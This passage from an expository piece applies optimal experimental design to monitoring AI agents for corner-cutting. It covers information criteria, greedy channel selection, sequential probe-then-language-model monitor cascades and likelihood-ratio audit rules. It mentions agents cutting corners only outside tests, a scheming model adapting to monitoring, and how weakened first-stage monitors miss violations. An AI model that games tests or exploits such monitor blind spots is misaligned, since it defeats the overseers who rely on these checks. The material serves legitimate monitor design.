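$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + F_u + F_w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the variance of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.4 and that of x₂ falls to 0.6.

### The A-, D-, E- and c-criteria

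One design may be better for x₁ and another for x₂, so the company needs a single number to rank the designs. Statisticians name the usual choices for this number by letters, a convention that Huan and colleagues trace to Jack Kiefer's work in the 1950s.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | tr(M⁻¹) | Sum of the variances of the unknowns |
| D | det(M⁻¹) | Size of the region of plausible values |
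| E | Largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | Variance of the worst-measured combination |
| c | cᵀM⁻¹c | Variance of one chosen combination, with weights c |

The classical versions use F alone in place of M. They don't work when the company uses only one channel. One reading cannot determine two unknowns, so F has no inverse. The Bayesian versions avoid this problem by including the prior.

In this linear Gaussian setting, the Bayesian D-criterion gives the same ranking as expected information gain. The entropy of a normal distribution with k unknowns and covariance matrix Σ is

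$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left[(2\pi e)^k \det \Sigma\right]$$

The covariance is the identity matrix before the readings and M⁻¹ afterwards. Subtracting one entropy from the other removes the constants and leaves

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\det I}{\det M^{-1}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det M$$

M does not depend on the readings, so the entropy falls by the same amount whatever the readings are, and that amount is the expected information gain. (A flag from the trace reader, by contrast, increased the company's uncertainty about a task.) The design with the largest determinant of M therefore has the largest expected information gain.

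The criteria disagree about the company's channels:

| Channels | det(M), larger is better (D) | Sum of variances (A) | Worst combination (E) | Variance of x₁ (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1.50 | 1 | **0.50** |
| v | **5** | **1.20** | 1 | 1 |
| w | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| u and v | 10 | **0.70** | **0.50** | 0.50 |
| u and w | 5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | **0.40** |
| v and w | **11** | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

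A company that could afford only one channel and used the D-criterion would choose v, which provides 1.16 bits, compared with 0.79 for w and 0.5 for u. But all 1.16 bits are about difficulty. The variance of x₁ stays at 1, so the company would learn nothing about corner-cutting.

This happens because adding a channel with weights g multiplies the determinant by 1 + gᵀM⁻¹g, where M is the precision matrix before the addition. The second term is the variance of the channel's signal, given what the company already knows, in units of the noise variance. It is 4 for v and 1 for u. A channel scores well under the D-criterion if its signal varies a lot, regardless of what makes it vary.

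With two channels, the company would choose v and w under the D-criterion, u and v under the A- or E-criterion, and u and w if it wanted to estimate x₁. Stadler (2023), in *Optimal design of experiments for inverse problems*, notes that different criteria typically lead to different designs, as they do here even though there are only three possible pairs.

We can see why u and w are best for x₁ by treating difficulty as extra noise in w. Difficulty and the ordinary noise each have variance 1, so w is equivalent to a reading of x₁ with noise variance 2. It adds a precision of 0.5 to the 1 from the prior and the 1 from u, for a total precision of 2.5 and a variance of 0.4. If the company knew nothing beforehand about difficulty, w would add no information about x₁ beyond what u provides, because difficulty could account for any reading of w.

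A channel that reveals nothing about corner-cutting by itself can still make another channel easier to interpret. Adding v to u doesn't help estimate x₁, but adding it to w does, because reading v lowers the variance of x₂ to 0.2. This reduces the effective noise in w from 2 to 1.2 and the variance of x₁ from 0.67 to 0.55.

Under some criteria, the best choice of channel can depend on the units. If the company measured difficulty in units twice as large, the variance of x₂ would be a quarter as large, and the best single channel under the A-criterion would change from v to u. The ranking under the D-criterion would stay the same, because the change multiplies every determinant by the same factor.

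Huan and colleagues also describe A-optimal design as maximising the trace of F and treat this as equivalent to minimising the trace of F's inverse, but the two aren't equivalent in general. Among the company's pairs, v and w have the largest trace of F, at 6 compared with 5 for u and v, yet u and v have the smaller sum of variances with or without the prior.

### Naming the quantity that oversight needs

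The company should therefore state what it wants to know before optimising. If it only wants x₁, it can use the c-criterion with weights (1, 0) or, equivalently, the expected information gain about x₁ alone. That gain is 0 bits for v, 0.5 for u and 0.66 for u and w together. Huan and colleagues extend this approach to any function of the unknowns. In one of their examples, a substance drifts from an unknown source, and the best sensor position for locating the source is very different from the best one for forecasting the concentration at a particular spot.

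Kurniawan and colleagues convert the precision they need in the final answer into a target information matrix J, then look for the least measurement effort that gives at least as much information as J in every direction. Entries of J for irrelevant unknowns can be zero, so the method puts no effort into learning them for their own sake. In a simulated shallow ocean, the sound that reached each receiver depended on the water, the seabed and the positions of two sound sources. The method located both sources to the target precision with 5% of the candidate receiver positions. If the company used this method to estimate x₁ without a prior, it would put all its effort into u.

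The D-criterion is more suitable when all the unknowns contribute to the answer. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used it to shorten an analytics agent's 519-question test, which took about three hours. They fitted a model with several hidden abilities to 287 past runs, then tried it on 287 later ones. Their sequential design chose each question to increase the determinant as much as possible, given the answers so far. With 100 questions, the estimated pass rate was off by 1.97 percentage points on average, compared with 2.92 for a sequential design that assumed a single ability and 2.94 for random questions. Some of this improvement may have come from the larger model also allowing some questions to separate strong runs from weak ones more sharply than others.

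She and Lin could not simply report the pass rate on the chosen questions, because informative questions may not be representative. Instead, they used the fitted model to predict the answers to the questions they had skipped. They eventually deployed a fixed set of questions spread across the range of difficulty, which was less accurate but easier to operate.

The company's x₂ would also be more useful if difficulty and corner-cutting were positively correlated. This is plausible, because in SpecBench the gap between visible and hidden tests was larger for bigger programs. But with a prior correlation of 0.5, reading v would reduce the variance of x₁ only to 0.8. The correlation would have to be about 0.79 for v to be as good as u.

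### States that no amount of data can separate

Suppose the company can read only w, but as often as it likes. It can then learn the sum x₁ + x₂ very precisely, but it can't identify x₁. For example, a sum of 2 could come from an agent that cuts many corners on ordinary tasks (x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0) or from an average agent on difficult tasks (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2), and both states produce the same distribution of readings.

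After n readings of w, the variance of x₁ is (1 + n)/(1 + 2n), which is 0.67 after one reading, 0.5025 after a hundred, and never below 0.5. A single reading of u lowers the variance to 0.5. The prior makes this problem easy to miss, because the company always gets a finite variance and a definite estimate. Without the prior, F would have an eigenvalue of zero, and the corresponding eigenvector would give the combination that the readings leave undetermined.

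A missing combination matters only if two states that produce the same readings can differ in the quantity the company cares about. If the company reads only u, for example, it can't identify difficulty, but it can estimate x₁ as precisely as it likes. Kurniawan and colleagues note that many scientific models make precise predictions even though the data barely constrain some of their parameters.

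Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this reasoning to tests of AI systems. The hidden state is a complete account of how a system would behave in every situation, including those outside the test. Two such accounts are equivalent under a test if they assign the same probability to everything the tester could observe. A test verifies an account only if no other account is equivalent to it. Santos-Grueiro proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot verify such an account. Good results show only that the system is one of those that would behave well on that test.

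The theorem concerns which systems are possible and doesn't estimate how common the troublesome ones are. A company could reasonably think that an agent that cuts corners only outside tests is unlikely, but it would need grounds other than the test results. If two states make the results equally probable, their odds relative to each other stay the same however many tests the agent passes. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the system. This would help if the internal signals differed between the two states, but they might not.

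### Designs that depend on a guess

In the linear example, F is the same whatever x₁ and x₂ are, so the company can find the best design without knowing either. This is unusual. Suppose the company gives the agent test tasks with a tempting shortcut and records whether the agent takes it. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a simple model:

$$p(\text{shortcut}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_1 - b)}}$$

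b is the tendency at which an agent would take the shortcut half the time, so a lower b means a more tempting task. With x₁ on the model's own scale, the Fisher information about x₁ is p(1 − p). As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains for questions of varying difficulty, this is highest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the result becomes certain.

The best task therefore depends on x₁, which the company is trying to find out. If it guesses that x₁ = 0 and uses tasks with b = 0, it expects an information of 0.25 per task. If x₁ is really −4, the agent takes the shortcut less than 2% of the time, the information per task is 0.018, and the company needs about 14 times as many tasks for the same precision. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal because it is best only when the true value is near the guess. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this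 dependence with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the most informative questions change drastically as a simulated model's ability rises during training.

The company could begin with a guess, test a few tasks, update the guess and choose again. If it has to fix the design in advance, it can average a criterion over its prior for x₁, which is the Bayesian remedy, or choose the design with the best worst case, which is the minimax remedy. Suppose it thinks that x₁ = 0 and x₁ = −4 are equally likely:

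| Test tasks | Information if x₁ = 0 | Information if x₁ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| All with b = 0 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| All with b = −2 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| All with b = −4 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| Half with b = 0, half with b = −4 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

If the company must use one kind of task, b = −2 has the best worst case. Either extreme has higher average information, however, at 0.134 compared with 0.105 for b = −2. But b = −2 has the lowest average variance, because variance is roughly 1 divided by information and so is very large for a very uninformative test. The company therefore has to decide what to average as well as what prior to use. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes both kinds of rule for choosing a fixed set of questions. One ranks questions by their total information across a group of models, and a more refined one repeatedly adds the question that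 most reduces the total standard error.

Splitting the tasks between the two extremes beats b = −2 whichever value of x₁ is correct. A mixed design can therefore protect against a bad guess with little loss. Both remedies still require judgement. Averaging doesn't protect against a value to which the company assigned zero probability, and a minimax design can depend entirely on the most extreme value the company considered. Huan and colleagues add that the minimax calculation is usually difficult.

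### When the model itself is wrong

The remedies above assume that the company has the right formula and is unsure only of the numbers in it. *Measure This, Not That* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual assumptions of model-based design, including a correct model structure and normally distributed measurement errors.

Suppose difficult tasks also lead honest agents to take odd-looking steps, so the true weights for u are (1, 1), but the company believes that suspicious steps in the action log depend only on corner-cutting. It chooses u and w as the best pair for estimating x₁ and expects a variance of 0.4. Because both channels actually measure x₁ + x₂, the average squared error of its estimate is 0.72. After 100 readings of each channel, the company would report a variance of 0.01, while the actual average squared error would be 0.99, about the same as if it had always guessed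 the average.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that a wrong model harms both the choice of measurements and their interpretation. They simulate a search for two objects that emit signals. With a correct model, the standard method measures close to the objects and finds them. When some readings are corrupted in a way the model does not allow for, the method explores poorly and fails to find both. Their alternative replaces the likelihood with a loss function that gives suspicious readings less weight, both in choosing measurements and in drawing conclusions, and it finds both objects in the same search. The experimenter still has to decide, before seeing any data, how much weight to give it.

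Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses how to select measurements, then an imaginary opponent changes the model to make them as uninformative as possible. If the opponent can make any change at all, the game is useless, because the opponent will make the readings independent of the unknowns and every design will be worth zero. The rules therefore limit how far the opponent can move from the experimenter's model. The best response to the worst allowed change is to update beliefs more cautiously:

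$$p(x \mid \text{reading}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{reading} \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means less trust in the model. The right value depends on how wrong the model is, so Abdulsamad and colleagues treat it as a modelling choice, like the prior.

This kind of caution would not correct the company's mistake about u. With α = 0.5, each reading counts half as much, so the company would still reach the same unjustified confidence after twice as many readings. It would do better to look for evidence that its statistical model is wrong. Under that model, the gap between w and u should change with task difficulty, which v measures. If the company also read v on some families of tasks, it would see that the gap did not change with v. With a budget for two channels, a design chosen only for precision about x₁ would have left out v. Huan and colleagues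 suggest hedging against such errors by including some measurements at random or spreading them widely, even when the chosen criterion would put them elsewhere.

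## Choosing a set of channels within a budget

The simplest way to choose a set of channels is to rank them by expected information gain and take as many from the top as the budget allows. This works only if the gains can be added together, and they usually can't. The action check provides 0.130 bits about a task and the trace reader provides 0.211, but together they provide less than 0.341 bits because some of the information is the same.

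### Redundant channels

To calculate the joint gain, the company needs to know how often each combination of readings occurs. Suppose the channels are independent given the state. This means that among violations, the trace reader is equally likely to flag a task whether or not the action check flags it, and the same holds among honest tasks. The probabilities then multiply, so both channels flag 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of violations but only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of honest tasks. Over 1,000 tasks:

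| Readings | Violations (of 100) | Honest tasks (of 900) | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 54 | 4.5 | 92% |
| Trace reader only | 36 | 85.5 | 30% |
| Action check only | 6 | 40.5 | 13% |
| Neither | 4 | 769.5 | 0.5% |

The average entropy over the four rows is 0.191 bits, so the pair provides 0.469 − 0.191 = 0.278 bits. If the company already has the trace reader, the action check adds 0.067 bits, about half of what it provides alone.

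The general formula for two readings r₁ and r₂ is

$$I(\text{state}; r_1, r_2) = I(\text{state}; r_1) + I(\text{state}; r_2) - I(r_1; r_2) + I(r_1; r_2 \mid \text{state})$$

The third term is the redundancy, the information that the readings carry about each other. For the company it is 0.063 bits, because both channels tend to flag violations. The last term is the information that the readings still carry about each other once the state is known, which is zero because they are independent given the state.

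If the two channels aren't independent, the pair could provide more or less information. Suppose the trace reader flags every task that the action check flags, perhaps because odd-looking steps also make the agent's reasoning look odd. Each channel keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but the pair provides only 0.215 bits, hardly more than the trace reader alone. If instead the two channels never raised a false alarm on the same task, and everything else stayed as in the table, the pair would provide 0.297 bits, because any task that both channels flagged would involve a violation. The company therefore can't calculate the value of a pair from each channel's rates alone. It has to run both channels on the same tasks and find out which of those tasks involved violations.

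Correlated errors are common among language models. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no medical questions and compared ways of choosing which models' answers to combine. Combining the answers of the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%. The top four were all OpenAI models, which tended to get the same questions wrong. Choosing each model for the information it added to those already chosen gave five models with an error rate of 16.3%. The improvement is small, but it required no extra queries.

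Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far such a group can improve. Their statistical model gives every question a shared difficulty that pushes all the models towards an error at once. If each model is right with probability α, and ρ is the correlation that the shared difficulty creates between any two, the error rate of even an unlimited number of models cannot fall below

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

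where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average correlation in the medical experiment was 0.55. At that level, models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong together on about 13% of questions. If a company had ten language models read the same trace, it should expect a limit of this kind, because a trace that misleads one reader will often mislead the others.

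Adding channels can make decisions worse. On a test of general knowledge, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to about 17.1% with all thirteen. An extra reading can't reduce the information available, but thirteen yes-or-no answers can combine in 8,192 ways, and the researchers had 8,000 questions to learn the meaning of each combination from. A company that has investigated only a few hundred violations would run into this problem with far fewer channels.

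### Complementary channels

Some channels are worth more together than the sum of their separate scores. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give the extreme case, in which two fair coins are tossed and the hidden state is whether they landed differently (their exclusive-or). Neither coin alone provides any information about the state, but the two together determine it.

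An equivalent case in monitoring might involve edits to test files. Suppose customers ask for such an edit on half of all tasks, and the agent makes one half the time whether or not the customer asked. A violation is an edit nobody requested or a requested edit the agent didn't make. The action log shows whether the agent edited the file, and the task description shows whether the customer wanted it to. Either source alone provides 0 bits about violations, but together they provide 1 bit.

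In this case, the first three terms of the formula above are zero, and the last term contributes the entire bit of information. A less extreme case is the number of files the agent opened, which was useful earlier only for interpreting the doubt in the reasoning trace. A company that dropped every channel with a low individual score would lose channels like this one.

### Greedy selection

A company with four channels can calculate the value of all sixteen possible sets, but finding the best ten channels out of a hundred this way would mean comparing about 17 trillion sets. The general problem probably has no method that is always fast. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) proved in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* that finding the most informative set of sensor locations is NP-complete, and nobody knows an always-fast method for any NP-complete problem.

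The usual alternative is greedy selection:

1. Start with no channels.
2. For each channel not yet chosen, calculate how much information it would add to the set.
3. Add the channel with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Choosing ten channels from a hundred this way takes 955 calculations. Suppose the company can run two channels and has a third candidate, a second trace reader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It flags only traces that the first reader also flags, and its false alarms occur on the same honest tasks as the first reader's.

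| | First trace reader | Second trace reader | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the first step | **0.211** | 0.186 | 0.130 |
| Gain at the second step | chosen | 0.005 | **0.067** |

Ranking the channels by their individual scores would select the two trace readers, for a total of 0.216 bits. Greedy selection picks the best pair, the first trace reader and the action check, for 0.278 bits.

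Greedy selection can go wrong because it never takes back a choice. How badly it can go wrong depends on whether channels have diminishing returns. Let F(A) be the value of a set A of channels. F is submodular if adding a channel X to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$F(A \cup X) - F(A) \;\geq\; F(A' \cup X) - F(A') \qquad \text{whenever } A \subseteq A'$$

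The action check met this condition above, because it added 0.130 bits to an empty set and 0.067 bits to a set that already contained the trace reader.

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a guarantee for greedy selection when F is submodular, an empty set is worth zero, extra channels never reduce F, and every channel costs the same. If greedy selection picks L channels, their value is at least

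$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)^{L}$$

of the best possible value for L channels. This fraction is 75% for two channels and 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as L grows. Krause and Guestrin proved that no method that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee a constant fraction above 1 − 1/e for information gain, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

They also showed when information gain is submodular. It is enough for the channels to be independent given the state. To see why, write the gain from a new reading X as

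$$H(X \mid A) - H(X \mid \text{state})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about X after the company has read the channels in A. On average, it shrinks or stays the same as A grows. The second term is the noise in X, which doesn't depend on A because of the independence. The gain therefore can't rise as A grows.

Subtracting the noise makes a large practical difference. A common older method drops the second term and picks the sensor that is most uncertain given the others. Krause and Guestrin compared the two methods on temperature sensors in a research laboratory. Five sensors chosen by information gain predicted the temperatures of different areas better than as many as twenty chosen by uncertainty. On traffic detectors around San Francisco, the uncertainty method selected sets that were slightly less informative than random ones. A company would make the equivalent mistake if it chose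 a channel because its flags were hard to predict, when they were hard to predict because they were mostly noise.

### When the guarantee does not apply

The exclusive-or case isn't submodular, because the second reading adds more after the first than it would alone. Suppose the company can read two channels and can choose from the task description, the record of edits and two weak channels that add 0.01 bits each. Greedy selection takes both weak channels, because at each step the task description and the record of edits would each add nothing on their own. It ends with 0.02 bits, while the task description and the record of edits together would have given 1 bit.

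Greedy selection also fails in less artificial cases. One example uses the three scores for estimating an agent's tendency to cut corners, x₁: suspicious steps (u), files opened (v) and doubt expressed in the trace (w). The company can average ten readings each of v and w, which reduces the noise variance of each to 0.1, but it gets only one reading of u. Alone, u reduces the variance of x₁ to 0.5, w reduces it to 0.52, and v does not reduce it at all. Greedy selection therefore picks u first and then w, for a variance of 0.34. The best pair is v and w, with a variance of 0.11. Measured in bits, greedy selection gets less than half the information about x₁ that the best pair provides.

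The three scores are independent given both unknowns, so the information they give about both unknowns together is submodular. But the company wants to learn only x₁, and v and w are not independent given x₁ alone, because hard tasks raise both. So whether the guarantee applies depends on which unknowns the company wants to learn, as well as on the channels.

It also depends on whether the company counts bits or money. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), another paper by Krause and Guestrin, proves that the value of information for a decision can fail to be submodular even when all the channels are independent given the state. The company's own numbers provide an example. A missed violation still costs 5 units:

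| Cost of an investigation | Value of action check | Value of trace reader | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.153 |
| 2.6 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0945 |

If an investigation costs 1, the company investigates everything the trace reader flags, regardless of what the action check shows, so the action check adds 0.067 bits of information but no value. If an investigation costs 3, the probability of a violation has to exceed 60% to justify one. Neither channel can raise it that high alone, but flags from both raise it to 92%. A company choosing channels greedily and counting only money would see no benefit in either channel and buy neither. Krause and Guestrin explain that it may take several observations to "convince" someone to change a decision.

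With a handful of channels, the company can avoid these failures by checking every pair and every set of three. If it has too many for that, it could at least look for channels that are likely to be useful together, such as one that records what the customer asked for and one that records what the agent did.

### Channels with different costs

When costs differ, the natural change to the greedy rule is to add the channel with the highest ratio of gain to cost, but this can miss a better choice within the budget. Suppose the action check costs 0.01 units per task, the trace reader costs 0.1, and the company can spend 0.1. The action check provides 13 bits per unit and the trace reader about 2, so the company buys the action check. The remaining 0.09 is too little for the trace reader, so the company ends up with 0.130 bits, when it could have had 0.211 by buying the trace reader alone.

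The loss can be much worse than this. A channel that provided 0.003 bits at a cost of 0.001 would also have a better ratio than the trace reader, and buying it would leave too little money for the trace reader. Krause and Guestrin describe a method that restores the 63% guarantee. It checks every affordable set of fewer than three channels, extends every affordable set of three by the ratio rule, and keeps the best result overall. This takes far more calculations than simple greedy selection, and they mention a faster method with a guarantee half as large.

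A company that is unsure of its goals could look for a set of channels that performs acceptably under several possible objectives. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem.

### Reading channels in sequence

So far the company has chosen its channels in advance and read all of them on every task. In a sequential design, it reads one channel and then decides whether to pay for another. This can save a lot of money when the first reading is enough to decide what to do.

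Suppose an investigation costs 2, so that the company investigates only if the probability of a violation exceeds 40%. The action check costs almost nothing and the trace reader costs 0.1 per task. If the action check raises no flag, the probability of a violation is 4.5%. Even a flag from the trace reader would raise it only to 30%, which is too low to justify an investigation, so the trace reader is not worth paying for on these tasks. If the action check does raise a flag, the probability is 57%, and the trace reader will either raise it to 92% or reduce it to 13%. The trace reader is worth paying for here because the lower result would make an investigation unnecessary.

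| Design | Traces read per 1,000 tasks | Investigations | Violations found (of 100) | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trace reader alone | 1,000 | 180 | 90 | 0.51 |
| Both on every task | 1,000 | 58.5 | 54 | 0.447 |
| Action check alone | 0 | 105 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Trace reader only after a flag | 105 | 58.5 | 54 | **0.358** |

The last design leads to the same investigations as reading both channels on every task, but requires reading only about a tenth of the traces. It finds six fewer violations than the action check alone, but its total cost is lower because the company investigates about 40 fewer honest tasks. A company that thought finding those six violations mattered more than avoiding those investigations would have to set the cost of a miss above 5 units.

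After each reading, the company recalculates the expected information gain, using the latest posterior in place of the prior. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, apply this to the game of Twenty Questions, in which the best next question depends on the answers so far. Calculating the gain at every turn takes a lot of computation, so they trained a language model to ask informative questions directly, using the gain as part of its reward. This more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, at less than a twenty-fifth of the running cost of a method that calculates the gain during the game. Their method assumes that an answer depends only on the hidden object and the current question, not on earlier questions.

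A sequential design isn't always better than a fixed one. In the linear example with u, v and w, a company that cared only about precision could do just as well by choosing all its channels at the start. A sequential design helps in cases like the action check, where only some results leave the company in doubt.

Choosing the most informative reading at each step can also fail. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) explains that a modest gain early on may give access to larger gains later. For example, the programming language of a task may reveal nothing about violations, but it could tell the company which of two specialised checks will work. A greedy company would skip this reading and might then buy the wrong check. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the idea of diminishing returns to sequential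 designs and prove that greedy choice is competitive with the best possible strategy when the extended condition holds. (The "adaptive" in their title refers to the choice of measurements and not to any change in the thing measured.)

### Sequential monitoring in practice

Developers already use this arrangement to screen conversations for misuse, usually with an activation probe as the first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used a small language model to screen all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model three times as expensive. The small model still accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost, because it ran on every conversation. Replacing it with a probe made the first stage almost free. In a month of trials on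 real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system cost about an eighth as much as the earlier version.

The probe also improved accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of monitors on attempted misuse from earlier tests. The probe's scores correlated less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with one language model caught more misuse than combining the two language models. They chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to compare them, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and language model.

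In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested a similar system for detecting harmful requests about cyberattacks. The system accepts requests that a probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Using the language model on less than 10% of requests cost about a fiftieth as much as using it on all of them and gave a lower error rate, although the error bars were wide.

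Past a certain point, calling the language model more often raised the error rate. An extra reading can't reduce the information available, but in the middle range the system discarded the probe's score and used only the language model's answer. Anthropic's system instead takes a weighted average of the two scores for every conversation that reaches the second stage, so it keeps some of the probe's information.

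### Which combinations of readings to investigate

A company with several readings of a task needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The Neyman–Pearson rule, named after two statisticians, uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings if the task is a violation divided by their probability if it is honest:

$$\ell(\text{readings}) = \frac{p(\text{readings} \mid \text{violation})}{p(\text{readings} \mid \text{honest})}$$

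The company investigates tasks in order from the highest ratio to the lowest, stopping when it reaches the false-alarm rate it will accept. No other rule based on the same readings catches more violations at that false-alarm rate.

Investigating a particular combination of readings catches a share of the violations but also adds to the false-alarm rate, because some honest tasks produce the same readings. The likelihood ratio is the share of violations caught divided by the amount added to the false-alarm rate. If a rule investigated a combination with a low ratio while leaving out one with a high ratio, the company could investigate the first less often and the second more often, and so catch more violations without raising the false-alarm rate.

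| Readings | Share of violations | Share of honest tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 54% | 0.5% | 108 |
| Trace reader only | 36% | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Action check only | 6% | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| Neither | 4% | 85.5% | 0.05 |

The action check's flag is stronger evidence of a violation when considered alone, but when only one channel flags a task, the trace reader's flag is stronger evidence, because the trace reader rarely misses a violation and the action check often does. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the company would investigate every task that both channels flagged and a random 47% of those that only the trace reader flagged. It would catch 71% of violations, compared with 60% using the action check alone and 45% using the trace reader alone.

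*Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* applies this rule to a sequential design. It illustrates the method of a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*. In the example, a company can run an activation probe for $0.000001 per output, a second monitor that reads the output without access to the model's internals for $1, and an audit for $20. It can spend an average of $1 per acceptable output and wants to audit as many violations as possible.

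Calling the second monitor on every output would leave no money for audits. The best design uses the probe on every output and calls the second monitor only when the probe's score is between −0.01 and 2.18. That happens for 19.6% of acceptable outputs and costs $0.196 on average. The remaining $0.804 pays for audits of about 4% of acceptable outputs. The company audits the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios, calculated from both scores when it has them and from the probe's score otherwise. This design catches 93.7% of violations.

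Hua and colleagues found the two thresholds by trying many pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much money was left, set the likelihood-ratio cutoff to spend it, and measured the share of violations caught. They had tried to derive the best range mathematically, but the budget made this difficult. Trying every combination is feasible for two to four monitors, though the number of combinations grows exponentially as monitors are added.

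The budget counts only acceptable outputs, on the grounds that violations are rare and false alarms account for much of the cost. This would not suit the company in our running example. If 10% of its outputs were violations, auditing 93.7% of them would add about $1.87 per output, more than the original budget. At one violation per thousand outputs, it would add about two cents per output.

### Old likelihood ratios and new data

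The Neyman–Pearson rule is optimal only if the company knows the likelihood ratios. Hua and colleagues estimate them from past scores by kernel density estimation, which calculates how common a score is from the number of examples near it. If the sample happens to contain few violations near a score, the estimated ratio there can be too low, even though higher scores should mean more suspicion. The rule would then audit some outputs with moderately high scores before outputs with higher scores.

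A commenter on *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* objected that the ratios, which come from a training set, may not hold in deployment if the estimates were noisy, the new outputs are different, or the model is scheming and adapts to the monitoring strategy. The commenter wanted to guarantee that a higher score never makes an audit less likely, and asked how to do this with two scores at once.

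One of the authors replied that widening the kernel, so that each estimate draws on more distant examples, eventually makes the boundaries smooth and monotone. In the example, increasing the width from below 0.32 to 0.8 reduced the share of violations caught from 93.79% to 93.19%. The author said he would prefer the smoother version in a real deployment.

That seems a good trade, but it addresses only part of the objection. Both percentages come from the same data that Hua and colleagues used to fit the ratios, so they show how much smoothing hurts if nothing changes, not how much it helps when something does. Smoothing should help with noisy estimates, because it removes dips that are due to chance, but it can't help much if violations start to produce different scores.

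Sequential designs are particularly vulnerable to such a change in the first channel. If the action check's sensitivity fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the design that reads traces only after a flag would catch 27% of violations instead of 54%. A better trace reader could not catch the violations that the action check failed to flag. The company would also read fewer traces, so it would have fewer chances to notice what the action check was missing.

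## Which signals from a language model carry the information

The company needs sensitivities and false-alarm rates for its own agent, and published results give only a rough idea of what to expect. Researchers have tested outputs, traces and activations on many current models, but they used different tasks and false-alarm rates, so the results don't give a single ranking of the channels. The company can establish a few points from theory before running its own tests, mainly about traces.

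### What a trace can add

Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, each of which knows exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, X, and the other also sees the trace, Z. Both guess the likelier value of the attribute Y, such as whether the program cheats. If reading the trace raises accuracy by δ, then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the attribute and the trace once the monitor knows the prompt, in nats.

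The bound comes from how much reading one trace changes the monitor's probabilities. The monitor's expected accuracy can't rise by more than the total change. Pinsker's inequality limits that change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average divergence is the mutual information. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the mutual information. The same steps support a bound half as large, because the total change counts every shift twice, once where a probability rises and once where another falls.

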